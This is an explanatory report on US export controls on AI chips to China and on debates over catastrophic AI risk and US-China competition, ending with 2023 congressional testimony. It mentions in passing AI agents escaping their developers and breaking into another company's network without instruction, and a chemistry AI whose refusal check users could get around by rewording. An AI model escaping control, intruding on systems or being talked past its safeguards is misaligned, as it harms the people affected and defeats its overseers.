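The density measure stops manufacturers from avoiding the licence requirement by dividing a large chip into a few small ones. An A100, with an area of 826 square millimetres, has a density of about 6.0. A third of an A100 would score only 1,664 but have the same density, so it would still need a licence. A quarter would score 1,248 and not need one, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

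| Nvidia chip | Computing score | Link (GB/s) | Density | Covered by 2022 test | Covered by 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | Below 600 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the correction. Its score is just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2, so it fell outside the new ranges. It is poor for training, but it has very fast memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model generates long answers. As reasoning models made that work more important, the H20 became more valuable than one would expect from its score.

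In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. The CSIS guide says that Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered even the second-generation version. The same update addressed a loophole by requiring equipment sellers to check for connections between restricted and unrestricted factories. SMIC had joined an advanced factory to an older one with an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them, so equipment sold to the older, unrestricted factory could serve the restricted one.

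### A military aim and a civilian effect

BIS (2023) described the controls as a way to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, but their effect was broader because the test was based on the chip, regardless of the buyer. A Chinese hospital network, a shopping site and a weapons laboratory all faced the same presumption of refusal, as did an American company that ran a data centre in China.

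Allen explained that narrower controls had already failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling advanced Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies bought the processors instead, and the university kept building leading supercomputers with them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also gives its armed forces access to commercial technology. Allen believed the Biden administration had concluded that it could keep chips from China's military only by keeping them from everyone in China.

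The Xeon case is good evidence that named military buyers can get around an export ban. It does not show how much military benefit China gets from a chatbot company's data centre, which one would need to know to weigh the burden on civilians. Allen also thought that the administration meant to keep the performance limit fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that the gap would widen each year. That aim makes more sense as a policy on AI in general than on weapons, many of which can run on modest chips.

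### Allies and enforcement

The United States acted before its allies had agreed to join. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), a December commentary that CNAS also published, examined why the administration had not waited for them. Its two tests for the timing were whether the controls would keep the goods out of China and whether they would avoid simply handing American companies' business to foreign competitors. On manufacturing equipment, it described Dutch and Japanese participation as "imperative". If a Japanese company could sell China the machines that an American company no longer could, the American company would lose a customer with little effect on China.

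By 13 April, when Allen testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he had added this point to his scheme as a fifth element: China must not be able to replace American technology by working with American allies (Allen 2023, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*). Congress created this commission, which is separate from the one on AI, to monitor relations with China. The Netherlands had already agreed in March to restrict some advanced lithography machines, and Japan had announced plans for its own controls.

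Allen was more worried about enforcement. Equipment is the easiest item to control because it is large and needs constant support from the seller. Chips are small and hold their value after several changes of owner, and he saw China evade the chip rules most flagrantly. BIS staff told him in interviews that their databases crashed routinely and that they did most of their work with Google searches and Excel. He and his CSIS colleagues recommended another $44.6 million a year, made up of $25 million for better technology and analysts, $18.4 million for 48 enforcement posts and $1.2 million for secure offices.

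The sum was small for a policy on which Washington was relying so heavily. Allen returned to the problem in CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, written before the 2024 election. BIS still had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police exports of every sensitive technology to every restricted country.

Allen also pointed out in his October 2022 essay that the rule depended on a chip's destination, not its owner's nationality. A Chinese cloud company could therefore buy chips for a data centre in India and smuggle some of them home. Officials who handled licence applications almost certainly noticed this gap too. The 2023 update extended the controls to 43 more countries, and American rules now cover companies with Chinese parents wherever they operate.

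### Evidence on the effects

Sales figures show that US chipmakers have lost a large share of the Chinese market. Nvidia and AMD supplied 95 percent of China's graphics processors in September 2022, according to Allen's testimony. In August 2026 Nvidia said its revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) described Chinese-made chips as having cornered the country's market. But official sales figures leave out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, so they overstate how much access China has lost.

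Smuggling is much harder to measure. Reporters at The Information found at least eight networks, each with transactions worth more than $100 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, one such deal would buy about 3,300 chips, or fewer if it included complete servers. A single successful shipment of that size could equip a serious AI laboratory, since DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3. The count of eight is a minimum because it includes only the networks that reporters could find, and it cannot be used to estimate the whole trade.

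DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which the 2022 test had allowed by mistake. V3 is therefore better evidence against the drafting of the first rule than against export controls in general, though critics often cite it as proof that controls do not work. A weaker model would not have proved that the controls worked either, because algorithms, talent and money also affect a model's performance.

Early predictions about manufacturing were too confident. Allen had written that the rule was an attempt to put SMIC's 14-nanometre line out of business. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. SMIC lacked the best lithography machines, so it printed each fine pattern as several coarser ones in succession, a technique Taiwan's TSMC had once used. This takes more steps and leaves more room for error. The phone chip shows that the third layer had not stopped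 progress, but it does not show how many good AI chips SMIC can produce, or at what cost.

Critics say the controls caused this progress by giving Chinese companies a captive market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument for years, and he had a commercial interest in it. Allen gives evidence of an earlier cause. In 2018 a Chinese government newspaper published a list of 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of them related to chips, so China was already trying to reduce its dependence four years before the rule. Both explanations can be true, since a government may want self-sufficiency for its own reasons and still find it easier to achieve once its companies can no longer buy the foreign product.

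### Diffusion, the H20 and the H200

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to close export routes through third countries. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and, for the first time, controlled the export of some trained models' parameters. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

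In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which halted sales. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales there. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which ended the plan to hold the limit fixed while the rest of the world advanced. The H200's computing score is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the original limit.

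The new terms took effect in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers and a 25 percent tariff. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers for domestic use. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the sales as a way to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", a reason similar to Huang's.

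For months, very few H200s reached China. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. The obstacle was now Beijing, which restricted imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, 24 times the 25,000 chips that could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months.

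This episode is evidence against the idea that renewed American sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia. Its implications for the original controls are less clear. Beijing might have protected its chipmakers anyway once they were good enough, or it may have learned from three years of restrictions not to trust an American supplier. The episode also means that low imports in 2026 no longer show how strict American policy is.

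The approvals also raised new doubts about BIS. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose listed address was an empty building. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front for a restricted investment firm. More money for enforcement agents would not have solved this problem, because the government itself had approved the sale.

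On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Two days earlier, BIS had released a rule on remote access, aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. Suppliers need a licence if a data centre will give such a company access to chips with a combined computing score above 12 million. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, these could train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in a little over four months, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. The limit would therefore hold back a company at the frontier much more than one content to follow a year or two behind.

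The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that strong demand elsewhere would make up for the loss. If that is right, the lost-revenue argument is much weaker than it was in 2022, at least while chips remain scarce.

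Lawyers have a different objection, which is that BIS may lack authority over rented computing power. BIS used to advise that renting it out was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough. Nvidia now supports legislation to settle the question, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

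Congress has meanwhile tried to take more control of chip exports. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, though neither chamber had yet passed the final text. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which might make another decision like the one on the H200 harder. The Chip Security Act would require manufacturers to track where their chips are. Darrell West of Brookings said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

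The third bill, the Match Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment in China. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in lithography, still expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Substantial equipment trade with China remains more than three years after Allen made allied participation the fifth element of the policy.

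## Arguments for reducing catastrophic risk while competing with China

The chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, but a lead does not by itself make AI safe. An American company that holds back a model for six months of testing gives Chinese companies six months to catch up. If it skips the tests to protect its lead, it may release a model that causes a disaster. In 2023 several national-security experts looked for ways to reduce the danger without losing the competition. They disagreed mainly about whether the United States could hold China back, whether China was more likely to have a serious accident, and whether China would keep an agreement.

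### Buying time

In *How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Paul Scharre of CNAS argued for delay. The article opens with an experiment in which Carnegie Mellon University chemists connected an AI system to a hypothetical laboratory and told it to make ibuprofen. The system worked out the steps. It would also write instructions for a chemical weapon from the First World War, and it refused to do the same for sarin, a nerve agent, only after looking up the compound's history online. The chemists warned that a user could get around this check by changing the wording.

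Anderljung and Scharre's argument runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI will eventually spread, through theft, cheaper hardware and more efficient training.
2. For now, training a leading model takes advanced chips, and nobody can make those without equipment from the United States, Japan or the Netherlands.
3. Chip controls abroad and licensing at home can therefore delay the spread.
4. Society can use the delay to build defences.
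5. So governments should adopt both measures and start on the defences at once.

Anderljung and Scharre's licensing plan was close to the one that CNAS researchers had sent to the White House in July. It included risk assessments before training and again before release. An agency in the Commerce or Energy Department could restrict a model, forbid its release or withdraw it later. The proposed defences included rules to stop DNA suppliers from sending dangerous sequences to unauthorised customers, and monitoring of sewage and airports for new pathogens. They rejected a pause because they thought the models were too valuable for companies to stop work on them.

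The think-tank experts wrote little about the American lead itself. They cared more about how long it would take for dangerous models to become widely available, and Chinese progress can shorten that time even if American companies stay ahead. Scharre later expected developers without the best chips to lag by two to three years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a late 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts Chinese models only six or seven months behind. Several Chinese companies publish their models' parameters, so a model with a dangerous ability could be free to download about seven months after an American model with the same ability comes out. That is enough time for software companies to fix many security flaws, but not for a government to build a national system for detecting pathogens.

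*Red Lines* (CNAS, 2026) describes the worldwide spread of advanced Chinese models as a significant and growing threat, whatever advantage American companies have. The delay may lengthen if Beijing changes its policy. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS has pointed to draft Chinese export controls as a possible move away from publishing model parameters.

It is also unclear who would use the time gained from chip controls. The Commerce Department can refuse a chip licence, but DNA suppliers, power companies and health agencies would have to build most of the defences. AI companies have little reason to use the time for safety work because, as Dan Hendrycks had argued at Brookings, a company that slows down alone loses ground. Anderljung and Scharre's licensing agency would have made all American companies wait. Without licensing, chip controls give those companies more time but do not require them to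 use any of it for safety.

### Where an accident is more likely to start

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS recalled that the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War came from a power station. While the superpowers worried about each other's missiles, a flawed reactor and a series of mistakes by its operators caused the explosion at Chernobyl, and Soviet officials made the consequences worse. Drexel and Kelley expected AI to follow the same pattern:

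1. An AI accident could do great harm even without superhuman intelligence, for instance by crashing markets or spreading malware beyond its target.
2. The harm depends on how careful the engineers are and how soon officials admit that something has gone wrong.
3. China does badly on both counts.
4. The danger of AI accidents is therefore most severe in China.

Drexel and Kelley have good evidence that Chinese officials suppress bad news. The government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months, and the virus infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774. China then spent $850 million on public-health measures to prevent another cover-up. Even so, seven million people had left Wuhan by the time the government acknowledged, in January 2020, that Covid-19 could pass between people. Drexel and Kelley explain that local officials risk their careers by reporting bad news, and that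 censorship stops the public from demanding reform afterwards.

Their evidence about engineers is weaker. They cite a survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents, but only 35 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The survey measured public opinion rather than laboratory precautions. They also cite He Jiankui, who secretly edited the genes of human embryos. That was reckless, but China imprisoned him for it.

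A comparison between countries also has to consider how many dangerous incidents each one has. If an incident in China were three times as likely to become a catastrophe, but American laboratories had five times as many incidents because they ran more capable models, the United States would still be the more likely source of a catastrophe. Drexel and Kelley accepted that America's pioneering role gave it a high risk of damaging failures, but replied that Chinese companies could copy American models and remove the safety features.

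The companies that disclosed escapes by their AI agents in the summer of 2026 were all American. Drexel and Kelley expected China to conceal such accidents, which weakens these disclosures as evidence against their argument.

Chinese views on AI safety have changed since these experts wrote. Matt Sheehan reported for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) that discussion of AI safety in China had shifted significantly in two years, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the country's new counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. In a 2026 commentary for Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, a scholar at a Beijing institute of international relations warned of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. He wanted outside evaluators to test leading models and apply stricter thresholds to any model that could help make biological weapons.

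Kelley had already questioned the value of such statements. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, when Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council asked about cautious voices in China, she wondered whether official support for standards was "all for show" and pointed out that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection. An honest public investigation of a Chinese AI accident would be better evidence of change than a new institute.

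### Interests that rivals share

Other experts thought China's fear of a disaster could be useful. CNAS had taken this view before ChatGPT's release, in an April 2022 commentary. It urged the US and China to reduce "existential threats posed by AI accidents", while acknowledging that calls for cooperation with China "routinely fall on deaf ears" (CNAS 2022).

The best-known version came in October 2023 from Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*:

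1. Only the United States and China can train the most sophisticated models.
2. Unrestrained AI could bring catastrophe to both, for example by helping small groups make deadly viruses.
3. Washington and Moscow were bitter rivals but still agreed to limit nuclear dangers that threatened them both.
4. Washington and Beijing should therefore discuss limits before their security comes to depend on AI.

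Kissinger and Allison proposed that Presidents Biden and Xi first talk privately, each explaining how he was stopping his country's companies from exporting risks. A joint group of scientists would then advise both presidents. In the United States, a commission modelled on the NSCAI would propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before release. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency might follow. Kissinger and Allison did not want a pause or a world government for AI, arguing that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all atomic weapons under a United Nations authority, and the Soviet Union refused.

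Most of the nuclear treaties that Kissinger and Allison list date from after the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted that neither could win a nuclear war. The United States and China may each still hope to win the competition over AI, which makes the nuclear comparison less encouraging. But Kissinger and Allison point out that the superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere while both were still seeking superiority, because fallout harmed their own citizens. Limits on AI that helps terrorists make pathogens would have a similar appeal, because neither government would give up much by agreeing to them.

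Two weeks later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more modest form of cooperation, modelled on the UN panel that assesses climate science. Its seven signatories included Jason Matheny of RAND, Eric Schmidt of SCSP and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The panel would establish what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what risks they posed. It would not make rules, so that governments that disagreed about policy might still accept its findings.

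Even agreeing on facts may be hard. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, argues that defining AI risk has become a new field of international competition. If an expert panel named loss of control as the chief danger, that would strengthen the case for restricting large training runs, and a country trying to catch up might see the finding as an attempt to hold it back. Evidence would also be harder to get than in climate science, because anyone can measure the atmosphere, while a panel on AI would have to ask companies for access to their unreleased models. Suleyman and colleagues offered to protect companies' trade secrets, but did not explain how outsiders could then check the panel's conclusions.

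### Cooperating with a country under chip controls

The journalist Robert Wright thought Washington had to rethink its whole policy on China. In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, Wright (2023) wrote that licensing American developers would not be enough, because AI was so dangerous that it required an international effort that included China. He wanted a shift towards engagement as large as the shift to containing the Soviet Union, which the diplomat George Kennan had set out in a 1947 article.

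When he spoke to Webster, Drexel gave reasons to doubt that this would work, though he was not answering Wright. He did not expect China to follow international norms without very reliable verification, which might come too late. He preferred monitoring dangerous work in Chinese laboratories and restricting China's access to chips. His doubts apply mainly to promises of restraint. If an American laboratory told a Chinese one about a flaw it had found in its own models, the Chinese engineers could check theirs for the same flaw without trusting anyone. Drexel's proposals could also make promises harder to obtain, since surveillance and chip restrictions would give China's government more reason to distrust the United States.

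Chip controls can also discourage an agreement if the United States intends to keep them whatever China does, because China then gains no chips by restraining its AI labs. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that China is most likely to engage on safety if democracies are clearly ahead. A weaker country may accept terms it would otherwise reject, but only if the stronger one offers it something in return. When the Trump administration relaxed the controls in 2025, it asked for a share of the sales revenue, not for Chinese commitments on AI safety.

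The United States and China have still reached some agreements while the chip controls were in place. Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear weapons two years after the October 2022 rule, and the United States announced the AI incident channel in September 2026 with chip restrictions still in force. Neither agreement required China to slow its AI development, so they are little help in predicting whether it would accept one that did.

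CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends both keeping American technology from Chinese developers and opening diplomatic channels with Beijing. It describes rivalry and coordination as in "constant tension", which officials will have to manage rather than resolve. Some of its other proposals would increase that tension. It advises Washington to rehearse ways to stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to prepare to steal the technology if China builds it first. Chinese negotiators who had read this advice would find it hard to believe that the talks were only about safety.

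### How to verify restraint

Kissinger and Allison argued that nuclear arms control would be difficult to repeat with AI because inspectors could count nuclear weapons, which are physical objects, while the main advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* adds that a single AI model may have both scientific and military uses, whereas the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear.

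The most developed answer is a treaty that relies on counting chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, sets out a draft under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding 25,000 chips in a data centre, but much less chance of finding a small team working on a better algorithm. MIRI admits that the treaty would give up the American lead and that verification might leak sensitive information, but argues that racing would be worse.

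Chip controls complicate this kind of verification. When American companies sell chips to China, inspectors can start from the companies' records. Chips made in Chinese factories leave no such records abroad, so if the controls push China to make its own chips, other governments will know less about how much computing power it has.

By 2025 Schmidt was writing about sabotage as well as scientific panels. With Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, he predicted that great powers would attack a rival's data centres before letting it build superintelligence alone. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the assumptions behind this argument. Deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage needs no treaty, but governments would still need to know what their rivals were doing. A government that overestimated a rival's progress might bomb a data centre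 unnecessarily, and one that underestimated it would act too late.

### Putting competition first

Some experts argued that the United States should worry most about falling behind:

1. The country that makes the best use of AI will gain economic and military power.
2. China could overtake the United States.
3. An AI catastrophe is much less certain than the cost of losing to China.
4. Precautions should therefore not slow American progress.

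In 2023 SCSP came close to this position when it called falling behind the greater mistake, though it took the risk of catastrophe seriously. The argument is incomplete, because even an unlikely disaster can justify expensive precautions. A 1 percent chance of ten million deaths is, on average, as bad as 100,000 certain deaths.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made a more careful case for competition in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025). They were arguing against people who wanted to win a race to AGI, some of whom also feared it. Horowitz and Kahn thought AGI was probably not close, and noted that researchers could not agree on a definition. They expected AI to resemble electricity, which no single country could monopolise and which took well over a century to get from the first battery to most homes. They therefore argued that the United States should concentrate on using AI well,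 for example by training officials and modernising government data systems. China was already doing this, and planned widespread adoption across industries by 2027.

Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026). CNAS is less sure, and describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing. If Chan is right, fear that China is racing to build AGI is a poor reason for Americans to cut safety tests.

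Horowitz and Kahn's technical forecast has aged less well. They described the leading models of 2025 as shallow reasoners that generalised poorly, but within a year AI agents had broken into another company's network without being told to. Their point about adoption does not depend on that forecast. Nor does catastrophic risk depend on AGI, since a model could help someone make a pathogen and still be bad at most other jobs. Horowitz and Kahn still wanted the government to address the danger by investing more in safety research.

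Schmidt changed his emphasis too. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes an article in which he and Selina Xu urged Americans to stop obsessing over AGI. Within about two years, he had called for an expert panel on AI safety, predicted sabotage to prevent superintelligence and warned against focusing too much on AGI. The three views are compatible, but officials would have had trouble turning them into one policy.

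### Safety as a way to stay ahead

In a November 2025 CNAS report, Egan and colleagues argued that safety and competition need not conflict, calling risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". They reasoned that an AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had turned people against nuclear power, and set US progress back by years.

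If Drexel and Kelley are right about Chinese censorship, this argument is stronger than the version Egan and colleagues gave. A public that never hears about an accident cannot demand a halt, so a disaster might delay American companies much longer than a similar one would delay Chinese companies. But the argument justifies only precautions that would slow progress less than the accidents they prevent, so it cannot justify a long delay to avoid a small chance of enormous harm.

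The recommendations were milder than those of 2023. Anderljung and Scharre had wanted an agency that could forbid a model's release. Egan and colleagues, who thanked Scharre for comments on their drafts, asked officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements failed. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and more money for the federal centre that evaluates AI models. They suggested that the United States share its methods for responding to AI incidents with adversaries, including China, since neither side would have to trust the other's promises.

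### The calls to slow down in 2026

After the summer's incidents with AI agents, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called in September 2026 for companies to develop the most capable models more slowly. Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. President Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and told the United Nations that he rejected any global scheme to control the technology, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

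ChinaTalk's estimates help show how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. They suggest that Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind, rather than six or seven, if their developers could not learn from American ones. If American laboratories stopped completely and Chinese ones continued at their usual pace, Chinese models might draw level after about seven months. But Chinese laboratories could not move ahead by copying, and their own work would need 13 or 14 months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. A partial slowdown would reduce the American lead by less.

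ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if American companies kept developing models but released them six months later. Chinese developers would have to learn from older models, so the real gap might stay the same or grow. But delaying release would not prevent accidents inside the laboratory, such as the escape of OpenAI's unreleased model.

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and considers this a more important advantage than being a few months ahead in research. The United States could therefore limit the computing power that companies use for research while they continue to sell AI services.

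These calculations assume that China remains short of chips. Chinese commentators object to combining a slowdown with chip controls. Amodei had asked for both slower development and tighter controls, and an industry analyst told the state-run Global Times, in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found Chinese technology and policy experts sceptical of a slowdown rather than opposed to it, much like their American counterparts.

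The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments talk directly about slowing frontier AI development, starting with how to define urgent safety concerns. If Beijing asked for chips in return for slowing down, Washington would have to decide whether to give up some of the advantage that allows it to slow down.

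## What the experts told Congress in 2023

Think-tank experts had a chance to put proposals on frontier models directly to Congress at two hearings in 2023. Jason Matheny of RAND and Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, testified at the first, on 22 June, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Murdick, Alstott and Gregory Allen of CSIS testified before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on 19 September. Alstott presented six detailed requests from RAND in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023) advised the senators to start by gathering evidence of harm.

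| Date | Committee | Witness | Former government post | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | House Science, Space, and Technology | Jason Matheny, RAND | White House technology official; head of IARPA | Companies should report training runs above about 10²⁶ operations |
| 22 June | House Science, Space, and Technology | Dewey Murdick, CSET | Deputy chief scientist, Department of Homeland Security | Track AI's harms and teach people when to trust it |
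| 19 September | Senate subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight | Gregory Allen, CSIS | Director of strategy and policy, JAIC | License the most advanced models |
| 19 September | Senate subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight | Jeff Alstott, RAND | White House technology and national-security official | Independent safety assessments before, during and after training |
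| 19 September | Senate subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight | Dewey Murdick, CSET | Deputy chief scientist, Department of Homeland Security | Incident reports and compulsory screening of DNA orders |

Committee staff usually arrange a hearing on behalf of the chair and the senior member of the other party. Margaret Hassan, the Democrat who chaired the September hearing, thanked the Republican Mitt Romney and his staff for working with hers on it. Each witness submits a written statement and then speaks for about five minutes. Members can send further questions afterwards. Matheny's replies to the June questions fill 11 pages of the published record.

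Written and spoken testimony can differ a great deal. In his written statement, Allen recommended licensing the most advanced models and making cloud companies check the identity of customers who develop or use those models. He mentioned neither idea at the hearing, which lasted almost an hour and a half. Alstott told the senators that some rules should cover models several times larger than any yet made, but he gave the figure an aide would need to draft a bill, 10²⁶ operations, only in writing.

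### Regulating models or their uses

In June, Matheny argued that safety was good for American business. He made the same comparison with nuclear accidents that Egan and colleagues would use in 2025, and said that government testing had helped the early aviation and drug industries win customers' trust.

Frank Lucas, the Republican chair, asked whether agencies could regulate each use of AI separately, as the Department of Transportation could set standards for self-driving cars. Matheny replied that with large models the government might not know the uses in advance, so testers had to examine the model itself. He thought federal contracts with cloud companies might be one of the best places to start. The government could require these companies to ensure that developers tested any large model trained on their computers. A month later, the CNAS researchers also proposed to the White House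 that the government use its power as a customer, but Matheny's idea would reach developers through their cloud providers.

Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can download, preferred rules for particular uses of AI. He compared AI to software, which governments regulate in aircraft or banks but not in general. This approach works well where an agency already supervises the activity, but it does not help with a terrorist who asks a chatbot for advice, because no agency supervises that use before the harm occurs.

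Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, was wary of licensing for a different reason. She feared that Congress and the agencies knew too little about a fast-moving technology to decide who should be allowed to build it. Registration would let the government oversee developers without making that decision. Gillian Hadfield took a similar position at Brookings in September, but expected licensing to follow once regulators had learned enough. Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had worked on AI ethics at Twitter, suggested that only products affecting many people should need a licence, so that students could still experiment.

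### The dispute over biological weapons

Hassan opened the September hearing by saying that Congress had paid less attention to catastrophic risks than to AI's other dangers. Romney said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful.

Allen told Congress that some weapons had been out of terrorists' reach mainly because they were expensive and complicated, and that this protection was disappearing. During one month of the Battle of Mosul in 2016, the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions, about 100 of them to deliver explosives, with drones that typically cost $650. The American biological weapons programme in the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, including more than 500 scientific experts. In the 1990s the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps with a handful of trained staff, although its biological attacks failed. Allen's third example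 was forged video and audio, which amateurs could now make on a laptop.

Little of this depended on frontier models. The drones at Mosul were ordinary commercial products, and gene editing had become cheap before ChatGPT. For the history of Aum Shinrikyo, Allen cited a 2012 CNAS study by Richard Danzig and colleagues, so CNAS was studying how terrorists might kill on a large scale a decade before its AI safety project. Allen made the connection to AI in his answer to Romney, saying that biosecurity rules rely on lists of known pathogens and that an AI system might help someone design a pathogen that is on no list. He wanted the government to fund research on recognising dangerous DNA never seen before.

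Alstott said that AI could already help non-state groups with attacks that would cause pandemics, and that without safeguards a single person would eventually be able to kill millions. He argued that someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain the fissile material, whereas a contagious virus multiplies in the people it infects. He therefore saw information as the last barrier to causing a pandemic, and he thought AI was lowering that barrier.

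Murdick disagreed, warning in his written testimony that recent coverage of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology class exercise on chatbots and pandemics "may exaggerate the threat". He pointed out that a determined person could find the same scientific protocols online, learn laboratory techniques from YouTube and order a genetic engineering kit meant for high schools. Since the information was already easy to get, he thought the government should concentrate on physical materials. Companies that made DNA to order did not have to screen orders for dangerous sequences, because the 2010 federal guidance was voluntary.

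Alstott and Murdick may have been thinking of different kinds of information. A published protocol lists the steps of an experiment but doesn't explain why a beginner's attempt failed. Aum Shinrikyo had trained members and still failed, which suggests that practical skill was part of the barrier. If so, a chatbot that could diagnose mistakes would be more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Researchers can test this by giving some teams an AI model and others only the internet, and RAND was running such an experiment. Alstott told Hassan that it was unfinished and that he could not discuss the interim results, so the senators heard that AI could help with an attack, but no one at the hearing could yet tell them how much.

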